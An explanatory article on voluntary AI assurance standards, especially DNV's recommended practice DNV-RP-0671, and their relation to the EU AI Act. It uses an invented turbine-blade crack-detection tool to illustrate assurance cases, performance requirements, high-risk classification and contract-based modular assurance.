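# Voluntary assurance standards for AI-enabled systems: how they verify performance and how they relate to the law

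## What assurance standards are and who writes them

An assurance standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published document that sets out how to show, with evidence, that a system containing AI deserves trust. Developers may use it to plan their tests, buyers to decide what evidence to ask for, and outside assessors to judge that evidence. International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write some of these standards, and private firms write others. DNV, a Norwegian company that classifies ships and sells certification and risk advice in more than 100 countries, publishes one numbered DNV-RP-0671.

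These standards are voluntary, but AI systems are also subject to laws that bind everyone within their scope. The most important is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the EU AI Act, which imposes mandatory requirements on "high-risk" systems. An engineer examining a product for assurance and a lawyer examining it for compliance can answer different questions about it.

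### Assurance, claims and evidence

The usual definition of assurance comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an international standard for systems and software engineering: "Grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a set of slides on DNV's AI work, starts from the same definition. Because the confidence must be justified, a buyer who is confident only because a salesperson was persuasive has no assurance, even if the product later works well.

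A claim is a statement about a system that can be true or false, such as a landlord telling a new tenant that the smoke alarm in the hall will wake anyone asleep in the bedroom. The landlord's evidence is that the alarm sounded last week when he held a smoking taper under it, and that a sound meter on the pillow gave a high reading. His argument connects this evidence to the claim by reasoning that the alarm detects smoke, the sound reaches the bed, and people wake at that loudness. It assumes, among other things, that the bedroom door is open, the battery is fresh and the tenant hears normally. If the landlord writes all of this down in order, he has a small assurance case, which is a structured argument that links claims to evidence and states its assumptions. Because the assumptions are written down, a tenant who sleeps with the door shut can see that the meter reading no longer supports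 the claim.

Assurance cases for engineered systems have the same structure with more layers. The diagram Hafver uses has a broad claim at the top, such as "System X is safe". A strategy breaks this into narrower claims, and the process repeats until each claim is supported by evidence. Facts, assumptions and a rationale accompany the steps, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can find the premise to challenge.

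Much of the evidence comes from verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation means checking that it also serves the use it was built for. If the alarm's maker specifies a certain loudness at three metres, a technician with a sound meter can verify it in any room. Validation would check whether the alarm wakes this tenant, behind this door, which it may not do even if it meets the loudness specification.

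Usage varies between documents, and "formal verification" has a narrower meaning than "verification". The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes formal verification as using mathematics to establish whether a system satisfies some requirement. It lists performance testing separately, as assessment against quantitative requirements or benchmarks fixed in advance. Both count as verification in the broad sense because both check a system against a requirement already written down.

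DSIT also defines assurance broadly, as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria, which may come from regulation, standards, ethical guidelines or an organisation's own values. Under this definition, legal compliance is one of several things assurance can cover. Casovan and Güçlütürk note in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act does not define the term, although it contains related mechanisms such as standards, conformity assessments and audits.

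### A constructed example: cracks in turbine blades

The product, companies and figures in this running example are invented. A developer sells wind-farm operators a tool for inspecting turbine blades. A drone photographs each blade while the rotor stands still. A vision model, a program trained on photographs in which people have marked the cracks, finds cracks in the new pictures. Scheduling software then ranks the cracks by length and position and books repair crews. A maintenance planner at the wind farm can change the order.

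The developer's central claim is that the tool misses fewer than 5% of cracks at least 10 centimetres long. Its intended purpose (the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions) is to inspect fibreglass blades on land in dry daylight. The operator also relies on human inspectors, who still examine every blade at fixed intervals, and on vibration sensors, which stop a rotor that starts to run out of balance.

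According to a summary in Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, DNV's recommended practice defines an AI component as a distinct unit of software that performs a specific task, and an AI-enabled system as any system that contains or relies on at least one such component. Here the vision model is the AI component, and the AI-enabled system also includes the drone, the camera, the scheduling software, the planner and the repair crew. DNV would have the assessor count people who walk beneath the turbines as part of the system's environment, even though they never use the tool.

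The distinction matters because an accurate component is not enough by itself. A model that finds nearly every crack is of little use if the scheduler sends the crew after the blade has broken. DNV also draws attention to what it calls agency, which covers how people use the component, how much authority it has over them and how far it acts without supervision. The tool has less agency if the planner approves each repair than if it books crews without approval. In DNV's view, more agency does not always mean more risk, because a component may do a task better or faster than people can.

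Verification and validation differ in this example, as they did with the smoke alarm. The developer could verify the central claim by running the model on photographs of cracks that inspectors have already measured by hand and counting the cracks it misses. Validating the system requires finding out whether it gets damaged blades repaired in time on the operator's turbines, with the operator's drones and in the local weather.

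### The documents a buyer may meet

A wind-farm operator who asks for proof that the tool works will hear of several kinds of document, and sales material does not always distinguish between them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body adopts for repeated or continuous use, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". An international standard comes from ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

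A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of an EU law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI. The Commission sets the deadline and decides what a standard must cover, and the standards body has one month to accept or refuse the request. Only representatives of national standards bodies may vote on adoption. The Commission and the standards body then assess whether the text meets the request. If the text satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, which gives the standard legal effect.

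"Technical specification" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the European Union's standardisation rules, it means any document that prescribes technical requirements for a product, process, service or system, which includes all standards. ISO uses it for a narrower type of publication, for work still under technical development or subjects on which its members cannot yet agree on a full International Standard. A document with "ISO/IEC TS" on its cover is of this second type, and buyers can expect its text to change.

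DNV, which publishes recommended practices such as DNV-RP-0671, is a company and not a recognised standardisation body. DNV-RP-0671 is therefore not a "standard" in the EU's legal sense, although engineers commonly call such documents standards. DNV describes the recommended practices in its offshore series as providing "proven technology and sound engineering practice". That description suits pipelines better than AI, where Hafver lists limited experience and knowledge among the difficulties of assurance.

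DSIT defines certification as an independent body attesting that a product, service, organisation or person has been tested against objective standards and has met them. A certification scheme is the set of rules for reaching that decision, and it takes its criteria from another document. A certificate is therefore only as informative as those criteria, and a buyer needs to check whether the certifier examined the blade-inspection tool itself or the management of the company that made it.

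| Document | Who writes it | Who can demand it | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, such as the EU AI Act | Legislators | Public authorities | Fines, or an order to take the product off the market |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | A buyer, by contract | No penalty, but the provider must show by other means that it meets the law |
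| International standard | ISO, IEC or ITU | A buyer or insurer; a regulator, if a binding rule refers to it | No penalty from the standard itself; perhaps a lost sale |
| Technical specification (ISO's sense) | ISO, often jointly with IEC | The same parties | The same, though buyers may insist less on a provisional text |
| Recommended practice | A company or industry body, such as DNV | A buyer or insurer, by agreement | Nothing, unless a contract names it |
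| Certification scheme | A certifier, standards body or trade association | A buyer or insurer; sometimes a regulator | No certificate, and no place in tenders that require one |

### What "voluntary" means

A document is voluntary when no law requires anyone to use it. International trade law makes the same distinction. The Jean Monnet Program's (2025) course material on the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade separates voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations. An imported product can be sold if it departs from a standard, but not if it fails a technical regulation.

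Voluntary documents often become binding because a buyer, insurer or regulator has made them a condition. The wind-farm operator might write DNV-RP-0671 into the purchase contract. The developer would then owe the operator an assurance case of the kind DNV describes, and failure to deliver one would be a breach of contract, with whatever withheld payment or damages the contract allows. An insurer might refuse to cover the turbines, or charge more, without a certificate. A regulator might attach a standard to an operating licence. The duty in each case comes from the contract, policy or licence and applies only to the parties to it, so a rival developer who sells to another wind farm remains free to ignore the document.

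Contracts can impose legal requirements in the same way. Under guidelines that the European Commission published for consultation in 2026, some systems in critical infrastructure count as high-risk only if the operator is officially designated a "critical entity". The operator need not tell its suppliers about that designation. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the operator may instead ask for high-risk compliance in its procurement documents. The developer of a blade-inspection tool could therefore first encounter the AI Act's requirements in a tender, without knowing whether the Act itself applies.

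The European Commission calls standards "voluntary, but decisive", since a provider's system is presumed to meet the legal requirements covered by a harmonised standard if the provider follows that standard and it is referenced in the Official Journal. DNV-RP-0671 carries no such presumption, and DNV does not claim one. According to the Operations Engineer summary, the practice does not provide legal advice to ensure regulatory compliance.

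### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. Or it may serve a use listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections; the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and exam scoring as examples. A provider, the party that develops a system or markets it under its own name, may conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document that assessment before the system reaches the market. High-risk systems must meet Articles 9 to 15, which cover, in order, risk management;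 data and data governance; technical documentation; record-keeping; transparency and information for deployers, the organisations that use the system professionally; human oversight; and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for regulated products.

The blade-inspection tool is a borderline case for this category. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so the tool's classification depends on whether it is a safety component. The first test in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, is intended purpose. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. A tool sold solely to make maintenance cheaper has no such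 function. But Article 6, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces in its amended form, also covers any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever purpose the provider states. The inspection tool could meet this second test, because a missed crack could lead to part of a blade landing on a public road.

Among its critical infrastructure examples, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) excludes predictive maintenance that is only one of several safeguards, and a tool that checks photographs of newly installed electricity meters. It includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, because a failure could let a bridge collapse with people on it. McCann FitzGerald reports that, under the draft, a system also has a safety function if it detects maintenance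 needs which, left unaddressed, may directly compromise the physical integrity of the infrastructure. This test comes close to the blade case.

With human inspections and vibration sensors still in place, the hypothetical tool most resembles the predictive-maintenance example and is probably not high-risk. The case for classifying it as high-risk would be much stronger if an operator with critical-entity status relied on the drone photographs alone instead of human inspections and sensors, even if the tool's code stayed the same.

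## Legal compliance and performing as intended

DNV advertises its recommended practice as going "beyond compliance". *Recommended practice for assurance of AI-enabled systems*, the company's web page for the document, states that AI systems "should not only meet legal requirements but also perform as intended". If a system can meet the legal requirements without performing as intended, a wind-farm operator who buys a legally compliant blade-inspection tool still does not know whether it finds cracks, and has a reason to pay for assurance. If legal compliance already requires evidence of performance, the operator may be paying twice for the same evidence.

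The argument behind the claim can be set out in three steps:

1. The AI Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. A system can leave all of these unharmed and still do its job badly.
3. Compliance with the Act therefore does not show that a system does its job.

The opening premise is close to the wording of Article 1, which also mentions trade within the EU and the uptake of AI. The premise about harmless failure is hard to deny. For example, in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, the European Commission discusses software that plans a home's heating around the household's habits. When this software fails, people are uncomfortable or pay more for energy, but nobody is in danger.

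The conclusion still does not follow unless the AI Act requires only the absence of harm. Legislators can also protect people indirectly, by requiring a product to work. For example, a law on car brakes protects road users by making manufacturers show that the brakes stop the car within a set distance, so a car that passes has brakes that work. Whether the AI Act does the same depends on its text.

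### What the Act requires of performance

Article 3 of the AI Act defines the performance of an AI system as its ability "to achieve its intended purpose". The definition of intended purpose, reproduced in the marked-up copy of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers what the provider writes in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A developer whose brochure shows the blade tool in use offshore would therefore struggle to argue to a regulator that the tool was meant only for use on land.

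Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test for performance in this sense. Testing must ensure that the systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose" and must take place before sale at the latest. Providers must choose metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, and these must suit the intended purpose. A metric is the quantity that testers measure, such as the share of cracks missed, and a threshold is the value the system has to reach. The blade developer's central claim, that the tool misses fewer than 5% of cracks at least 10 centimetres long, already includes both a metric and a threshold.

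Three other articles support the test. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, so photographs of clean blades at noon would be poor evidence that a tool works on dirty blades in winter. Article 15 requires the system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and, under Article 13, describe any known circumstances that could affect those levels.

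When the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the Act, it explained that "accuracy" means a system's capability to perform its task, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, 2026). Reading accuracy narrowly, as the percentage of answers a model gets right, would weaken the requirement. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) also interprets accuracy as performance in the Article 3 sense.

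The European Commission's draft guidelines come even closer to DNV's wording, describing the high-risk requirements as ensuring that systems "perform accurately and as intended". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that such guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national authorities to follow them. The objection to DNV does not depend on the guidelines, because Article 9 itself requires testing for the intended purpose.

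The Act will require high-risk systems to perform as intended from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. As stated, DNV's contrast between meeting legal requirements and performing as intended holds for these systems only until then.

### What the Act leaves to the provider

The Act does not specify a metric or a figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four decisions left to the provider: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them on representative data, and where to set the threshold. Each decision involves judging which errors matter most.

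Their example is a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. The same thing can happen with blades. If 50 out of 10,000 photographs show a crack, a program that never reports one is 99.5% accurate but misses every crack. The problem is clear from the developer's own metric, the share of real cracks missed, which would be 100%.

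A less extreme choice is harder to criticise. If the developer sets the model to report even faint marks, it will miss fewer cracks, but crews will climb more towers only to find shadows. Someone has to decide how many wasted trips are acceptable for each crack found, and the Act does not specify this. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

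The provider must at least justify its metrics in the technical documentation, and a competent reader would reject the 99.5% figure. But most providers are allowed to assess their own conformity, so an outside reader may see the justification only after the product is on sale, if at all.

DNV contrasts its practice with "ticking boxes", and one study might seem to show that the phrase fits the Act. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four raters classified. Only 27 (31%) directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as unrepresentative data. Another 40 concerned processes, including all 18 requirements in Article 9, and 20 concerned documents.

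This is weaker evidence of box-ticking than it looks, because the raters' scheme classes the duty to test as a process requirement even though the tests measure performance. All four raters also came from the same institution and had backgrounds in AI engineering or research, and they agreed least often about which requirements addressed AI-specific risks. Schnitzer and colleagues make a narrower but more useful observation that Article 15 spells out particular cyberattacks, such as tampering with training data, but leaves accuracy and robustness abstract.

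An assurance case has a similar weakness, because its argument can be sound even if the developer and the assessor have chosen an undemanding top-level claim. The practical difference is who can read the reasoning. Under the Act, the technical documentation is for authorities and notified bodies (the outside assessors that EU law recognises), while the buyer receives the instructions for use. The wind-farm operator would learn that the tool misses 5% of cracks, but not necessarily why the developer thinks 5% is good enough. An operator who has paid for an assurance case can read that argument and dispute it before signing.

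### Four meanings of "beyond"

Whether assurance goes beyond compliance also depends on whether "beyond" means covering more systems, protecting more interests, setting stricter requirements or supplying a more specific method.

DNV's claim is strongest when judged by the number of systems it applies to, because the AI Act's accuracy requirement covers only high-risk systems. A provider of warehouse forecasting software or a translation tool may have other duties under the Act, but it does not have to show that the product works, so a useless product can still comply. Other laws may fill part of the gap. The Act leaves consumer protection and product safety rules in place, and a seller who breaks a promise about performance may be in breach of contract.

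Assurance can also protect more interests than the Act does. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A buyer also cares about money and uptime, but the Commission's draft does not count purely financial loss or minor service degradation as endangerment. If the blade tool keeps stopping healthy turbines, the operator loses income even though no one is at risk in the Act's sense.

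Article 1 mentions environmental protection, and serious environmental harm caused by an AI system counts as a "serious incident", but Article 9 does not list the environment as a separate interest. An operator who wants evidence that the inspection drone does not disturb nesting birds should therefore ask for it.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently for their intended purpose, whatever that purpose is, so the legal requirements can extend to commercial interests as well as public ones. If a developer sells a high-risk tool partly as a way to reduce downtime, it arguably has to test whether the tool does so. Authorities will probably concentrate on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, because the Commission's request to the standards bodies links the assessment of accuracy to those risks.

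The Act sets no numerical level, so it is difficult to tell whether a requirement is stricter than the law. If an operator insists on a threshold of 1% where the developer's documents justify 5%, the requirement is stricter than the developer's, but it is stricter than the law only if 5% was already "appropriate". The legal level may also change. Article 8 requires compliance to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so authorities might eventually expect a level that many buyers obtain by contract.

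DNV makes one claim about rigour, contrasting the continuous validation in its practice with "rubber stamps" that stay valid for a fixed period, such as five years. This is a fair criticism of some certificates, but it does not distinguish the practice from the law on high-risk systems, because Article 9 also requires risk management throughout a system's life.

For high-risk systems, a voluntary standard can most usefully go beyond the law by providing a more specific method. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the Act's robustness requirement is general because the law has to cover many kinds of AI, and that detailed standards are needed to complement it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy and robustness to help with procedure but leave the difficult choices to providers. A voluntary standard could help by showing engineers how to get from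 a broad claim to particular tests.

But a method for meeting a legal requirement is an aid to compliance. DNV also describes its practice this way, as a "practical interpretation of legal requirements" that helps people gather evidence for their compliance claims. Both descriptions can be true, as long as a buyer does not count the same evidence as both compliance and something extra.

How much a detailed method adds depends on the task. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that Article 15 suits tasks that are easy to specify, such as image recognition tested on labelled pictures, but is much harder to apply to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The crack-finding model's task is easy to specify.

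### A hiring tool that predicts nothing

A program that gives each job applicant a random score favours no group over another, and its scores don't help the employer identify who would do the job well. It seems to be an ideal example for DNV of a system that respects everyone's rights but doesn't perform at all.

The example holds only until December 2027, when Articles 9 and 15 begin to apply. Annex III lists systems that evaluate job candidates, and the Commission interprets "evaluate" to include producing a score that appreciably influences the decision, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. If the provider sells the program as a predictor of success in the job, random scores cannot meet any threshold appropriate to that purpose, so the provider would be in breach of both articles.

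A more careful provider could cause more trouble by selling, for example, a tool that measures how closely a CV matches the wording of the job advertisement. The tool may do this reliably and pass every test against its stated purpose without predicting who will be good at the work, because a CV's wording may have little to do with that. The provider could be fully compliant while the employer, who wanted better staff, gets no benefit.

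Assurance would help this employer only if the claim were about the right thing, such as how the people hired perform after a year. The Act also gives the employer some help. If the provider's advertisements promise better hires, that promise counts towards the intended purpose, and the narrow wording in the manual protects the provider less. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for providers, including whether the deployer can understand the declared accuracy levels and metrics. An employer who understood that "94% accurate" referred to matching words might not buy the tool.

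Some recruitment software can be lawful and still work badly, even after 2027. Under the Commission's draft, a program that only converts application files between formats may count as performing a preparatory task, which takes it out of the high-risk category unless it also profiles people. Such a program could corrupt a third of the CVs it converts without breaching the accuracy requirement for high-risk systems.

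### A system that works and is illegal

Performance does not establish compliance either. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Suppose a program could detect anger in a caller's or employee's voice without error. If a call centre uses it on customers, it is one of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system and is allowed if it meets the requirements. If the call centre uses it to monitor its own staff's moods, the ban applies, and under the draft guidelines no safeguard can make that use lawful. The model and its test results are the same in both cases, so a buyer cannot tell from the performance evidence which use is legal.

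The 2026 amendments to the Act ban systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Such a system performs well, in the Article 3 sense, when its images are convincing, so better performance makes it more harmful. The ban can also cover an image generator built for other purposes, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

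DNV's wording calls for both legal compliance and performance as intended, so performance cannot substitute for legality. The slogan "beyond compliance" is less precise. A buyer could easily take it to mean that a system with a good assurance case must also comply with the law, when the case may contain only performance claims.

### The blade tool and the new definition of a safety component

How the Act applies to the blade-inspection tool depends almost entirely on whether the tool is a safety component, either because its purpose is to reduce danger or because its failure would cause danger. The original Act contained both tests but did not define "safety function". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, in part by tying that term to the purpose the provider intends.

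According to Recital 7 of the amending regulation, the wording was changed because providers could not work out from it whether their systems qualified, and because it risked making the high-risk category too wide. The recital excludes systems intended solely for functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience. Recitals only explain a law, but the amended Article 6 makes a similar exclusion binding, except for systems whose failure would be dangerous.

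The Commission uses a gas appliance to illustrate the two routes by which software can count as a safety component. Software that makes the burner more efficient has no safety function, because its purpose is to save fuel, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide. A heating planner is not a safety component if a fault in it could only raise the bills.

The version of the blade tool that only schedules repairs resembles the heating planner. With human inspectors and vibration sensors still in place, it is probably outside the high-risk category. If so, the Act's accuracy requirement does not apply, and the developer does not have to test the tool for missed cracks, even if it misses 40% of them. DNV's claim is right about this version, because the developer has to prove the 5% figure only if the operator writes that duty into the contract. The 2026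 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, which has probably put more systems in this position.

Suppose the developer sells a second version, which decides whether a turbine may run while people are on a footpath below it. Its purpose is to prevent injury, so it has a safety function. The Commission's draft gives a similar example, an AI system that stops infrastructure from starting up when it detects abnormal behaviour. If the tool is high-risk, the developer has to justify missing up to 5% of long cracks when a blade could fall on someone, and an authority may find that 5% is too many. An assurance case could help the developer make that argument and the operator check it, but the law would impose the duty to perform.

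The boundary is uncertain in two respects. First, the Commission published its draft guidance before the amendment, and for critical infrastructure the draft includes only systems with a listed safety function. The amended Article 6 also includes systems that are dangerous when they fail, and it prevails over the draft because it is binding. Second, Article 3 covers danger to property, but the sentence in Article 6 that brings dangerous systems back in mentions only health and safety. It is unclear how this affects a tool whose failure could destroy an unattended turbine and nothing else.

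The tool's legal status also depends on who operates it, because the Commission's draft limits this category to designated critical entities. If a national power company and a village cooperative used the same tool on turbines above similar footpaths, only the power company's tool would have to meet Articles 9 to 15 under this category. The cooperative's tool might still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, if machinery law requires an outside body to assess it. If not, an assurance case may be the only document in which anyone has to state how many cracks the tool may miss before the turbine is run above people.

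## How the DNV recommended practice builds an assurance argument

If the village cooperative wants an assurance case for its turbines, someone has to write down what the blade tool must do, who is responsible for each part of it, and why the evidence is good enough. DNV's recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (September 2023), describes how to do this. It explains how to learn enough about a system to be confident in it, develop requirements for that particular system, and show that the system meets those requirements and any applicable standards throughout its life.

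Because the requirements are "case-specific", DNV sets no maximum miss rate for crack detectors. The developer and the operator have to propose and defend a figure. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), traces this approach to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged firms to comply without thinking, and that many rules were out of date before or soon after they took effect. Britain therefore began to require operators of hazardous sites to assess their own risks and justify their precautions. Interest in this approach grew after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025, *A modular risk concept for complex systems*).

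The practice excludes organisations, including their management systems and work processes. An assessor who follows it checks whether the blade tool finds cracks, but does not audit how the developer hires engineers or handles complaints. According to *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, a DNV web page promoting the practice, any organisation that makes, sells, uses, depends on or is affected by an AI-enabled system may apply it. A walkers' club could in principle write an assurance case for the turbines beside its path, but it would need test data that only the developer has.

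### From interests to evidence

DNV names six principles: stakeholder focus, evidence-based argumentation, a systems approach, a risk-based approach, modularity and a lifecycle perspective. DNV's *AssuranceOps*, an article for machine-learning engineers, describes the four steps an assessor follows to apply them.

The work starts with the "assurance basis": a description of the system, a list of the people it affects and what they care about, and some initial claims. The assessor needs stakeholder focus and the systems approach to draw up this list, because one based only on the vision model would omit the walkers and the repair crews. Next, the assessor plans how to support each claim, and spends most effort where little is known and the possible harm is large. The parties then gather evidence through tests, simulation and monitoring. Finally, the assessor judges whether the evidence justifies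 confidence. If it does not, the parties change the system or gather more evidence. They repeat the cycle when the system or its surroundings change, which is what DNV means by a lifecycle perspective.

For example, walkers don't want a blade to break above them. The assessor turns this interest into a claim: "Crews repair every long crack before the blade can fail." The claim leads to several requirements. The model must miss no more than a set share of long cracks, the operator must fly the drone often enough, and the crews must finish repairs within a set number of days. Test results, flight logs and repair records are the evidence that each requirement is met.

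A DNV programme director explains in *How to trust systems with AI inside* (Pedersen, 2023) that assessors also write legal and other requirements as claims. The people affected then "validate" the claims, meaning they check whether these are the right claims to make, so that unjust or irrelevant ones can be corrected before anyone pays to prove them. Evidence is then used to verify whether each claim is true.

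Stakeholders may want incompatible things, such as accuracy and privacy in Hafver's example. The blade tool has the same conflict because sharper photographs show finer cracks but also the faces of people on the footpath. The assurance case gives the operator and the walkers a shared record of the drawbacks of each choice, but it does not determine how sharp the photographs should be.

### Why the component's accuracy is not enough

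DNV wants an assessor to examine an AI component's "characteristics", which include accuracy, robustness, possible bias, privacy, security, and how well people can interpret the component and explain its decisions. According to the summary in Operations Engineer, an assessor can only understand how these characteristics affect people by looking at the whole system. The effect also depends on the component's agency, including how closely people supervise it.

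Suppose that 20 of every 100 marks the vision model reports as cracks are only shadows. The effect of this error rate depends on how the reports are used. If the maintenance planner checks each photograph before approving a repair, the planner only has to glance at 20 photographs and dismiss them. If the scheduling software books crews without approval, crews climb towers 20 times for nothing and risk falling each time. If the software is also allowed to stop a turbine, the operator loses income from 20 needless shutdowns.

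Human oversight alone does not remove the problem. A planner who sees many shadows marked as cracks may begin to reject marks after a quick look, including those on real cracks. Neither tests of the model nor an interview with a planner who had never used the tool would reveal this. Engineers call such behaviour emergent because it arises from how the parts interact. *AssuranceOps* similarly warns that ships' crews may come to rely on automation in unexpected or unsafe ways.

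In the same article, the claim that a ship can navigate safely when visibility drops depends on two narrower claims: that the vision model works in reduced visibility, and that the navigation system remains robust under those conditions. Different companies may hold the evidence for these two claims.

### Modules and contracts

McGeorge and Glomsrud report that DNV's researchers tried to write a single assurance case for an autonomous passenger ferry but found it was not practically possible. The argument needed too many steps with too many dependencies, and responsibility was spread over several parties who did not necessarily want to share all their details with each other.

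The DNV recommended practice divides the assurance case into modules. In Hafver's description, each actor who carries out the assurance process produces a module about its own part, and assurance contracts keep the modules consistent. "Contract" is used here in the software engineering sense, meaning a description of what a component needs and what it delivers. The parties can't enforce it in court unless they also write it into a legal agreement.

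McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, define such a contract as a pair:

K = (A, G)

Here A is a set of assumptions about everything outside the component, and G is a guarantee about how the component behaves. The component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever all the assumptions in A hold. If any assumption fails, the contract does not require G to hold.

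A refinement links two contracts. It is a claim that an assumption in one contract must be true whenever a particular guarantee, or another assumption, elsewhere in the system is true.

*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) describes a contract for the ferry's motion planner, which guarantees instructions that keep the ferry in a safe state. The contract assumes, among other things, that the planner receives the position, speed and heading of every obstacle to an agreed accuracy, which the sensing system's contract guarantees. People can also be parties, as when whoever deploys the ferry guarantees that it has a valid route and a safe minimum distance from obstacles. The planner's contract relies on this guarantee too.

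The assessor can then examine each piece separately, with two questions from McGeorge and Glomsrud's 2025 paper:

- For each contract, could the guarantee fail even if all the assumptions are true?
- For each refinement, could the guarantee be true while the assumption that depends on it is false?

The assurance case has one module for each contract and one for each refinement. In their 2024 paper, McGeorge and Glomsrud advise engineers to keep project plans and descriptions of test methods out of the argument. If an established method exists for part of the work, engineers should refer to it in the argument, justify its use and present its results as evidence. This keeps the argument short, and a camera engineer can write a module about cameras without learning the theory of contracts.

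### The blade tool as three contracts

The invented blade case involves only three actors. The developer sells the complete tool and is responsible for the top claim, that the tool misses fewer than 5% of cracks at least 10 centimetres long. The operator flies the drone, and a separate company supplies the camera.

| Actor | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera supplier | The drone is no more than 8 metres from the blade, in daylight, with a clean lens | Each pixel covers no more than 1 millimetre of blade |
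| Model developer | The photographs show details 1 millimetre across, on dry fibreglass blades | The model misses no more than 3% of the long cracks in the photographed area |
| Turbine operator | The drone and camera work as their manuals describe | Pilots keep within 8 metres, fly only in dry daylight, clean the lens and photograph at least 98% of each blade |

The developer's 3% limit is stricter than the 5% in the top claim because the model cannot find a crack that nobody photographed. If cracks are spread evenly over the blade, 2% of them lie outside the photographs. The model misses up to 3% of the other 98%, or another 2.94%. The whole tool therefore misses up to 4.94% of long cracks, just under the 5% limit. If the operator photographed only 97% of each blade, the figure would be 5.91% and the claim would fail.

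The assessor finds a gap when examining the refinement between the camera and the model. The supplier guarantees how much of the blade each pixel covers, but the developer assumes that the photographs show fine detail. Gusty wind shakes the drone and blurs the photographs, so the supplier can meet its guarantee without providing the detail the developer assumed. The supplier could fit a faster shutter, the operator could agree not to fly in strong wind, or the developer could train the model on blurred photographs and relax the assumption. Each remedy costs a different company money, so they have to negotiate. Suppose the operator accepts a wind limit.

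Next the parties need evidence for the guarantees. Glomsrud and colleagues distinguish observations of how a component behaves, insights into how it works internally, and circumstantial evidence about the people who built it. For the model, the developer could offer test results on photographs of measured cracks, an analysis of which features the model responds to, and its own record with earlier inspection tools. The record is evidence about the organisation, even though the practice does not cover assurance of organisations. This kind of evidence is the weakest of the three, because competent developers can still make a model that performs poorly.

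Some of the observations may come from simulation, which lets the developer test conditions that are rare or dangerous in the field. Glomsrud and colleagues use the contract to work out what a simulator must reproduce. If the contract assumes dry blades, correct distance and limited blur, the simulated photographs must vary across those conditions and match what the real camera would record. They do not settle how to derive a full test plan from a contract, which they describe as ongoing research. Separate statistical methods are needed to determine how many cracks a test must include to support the 3% figure.

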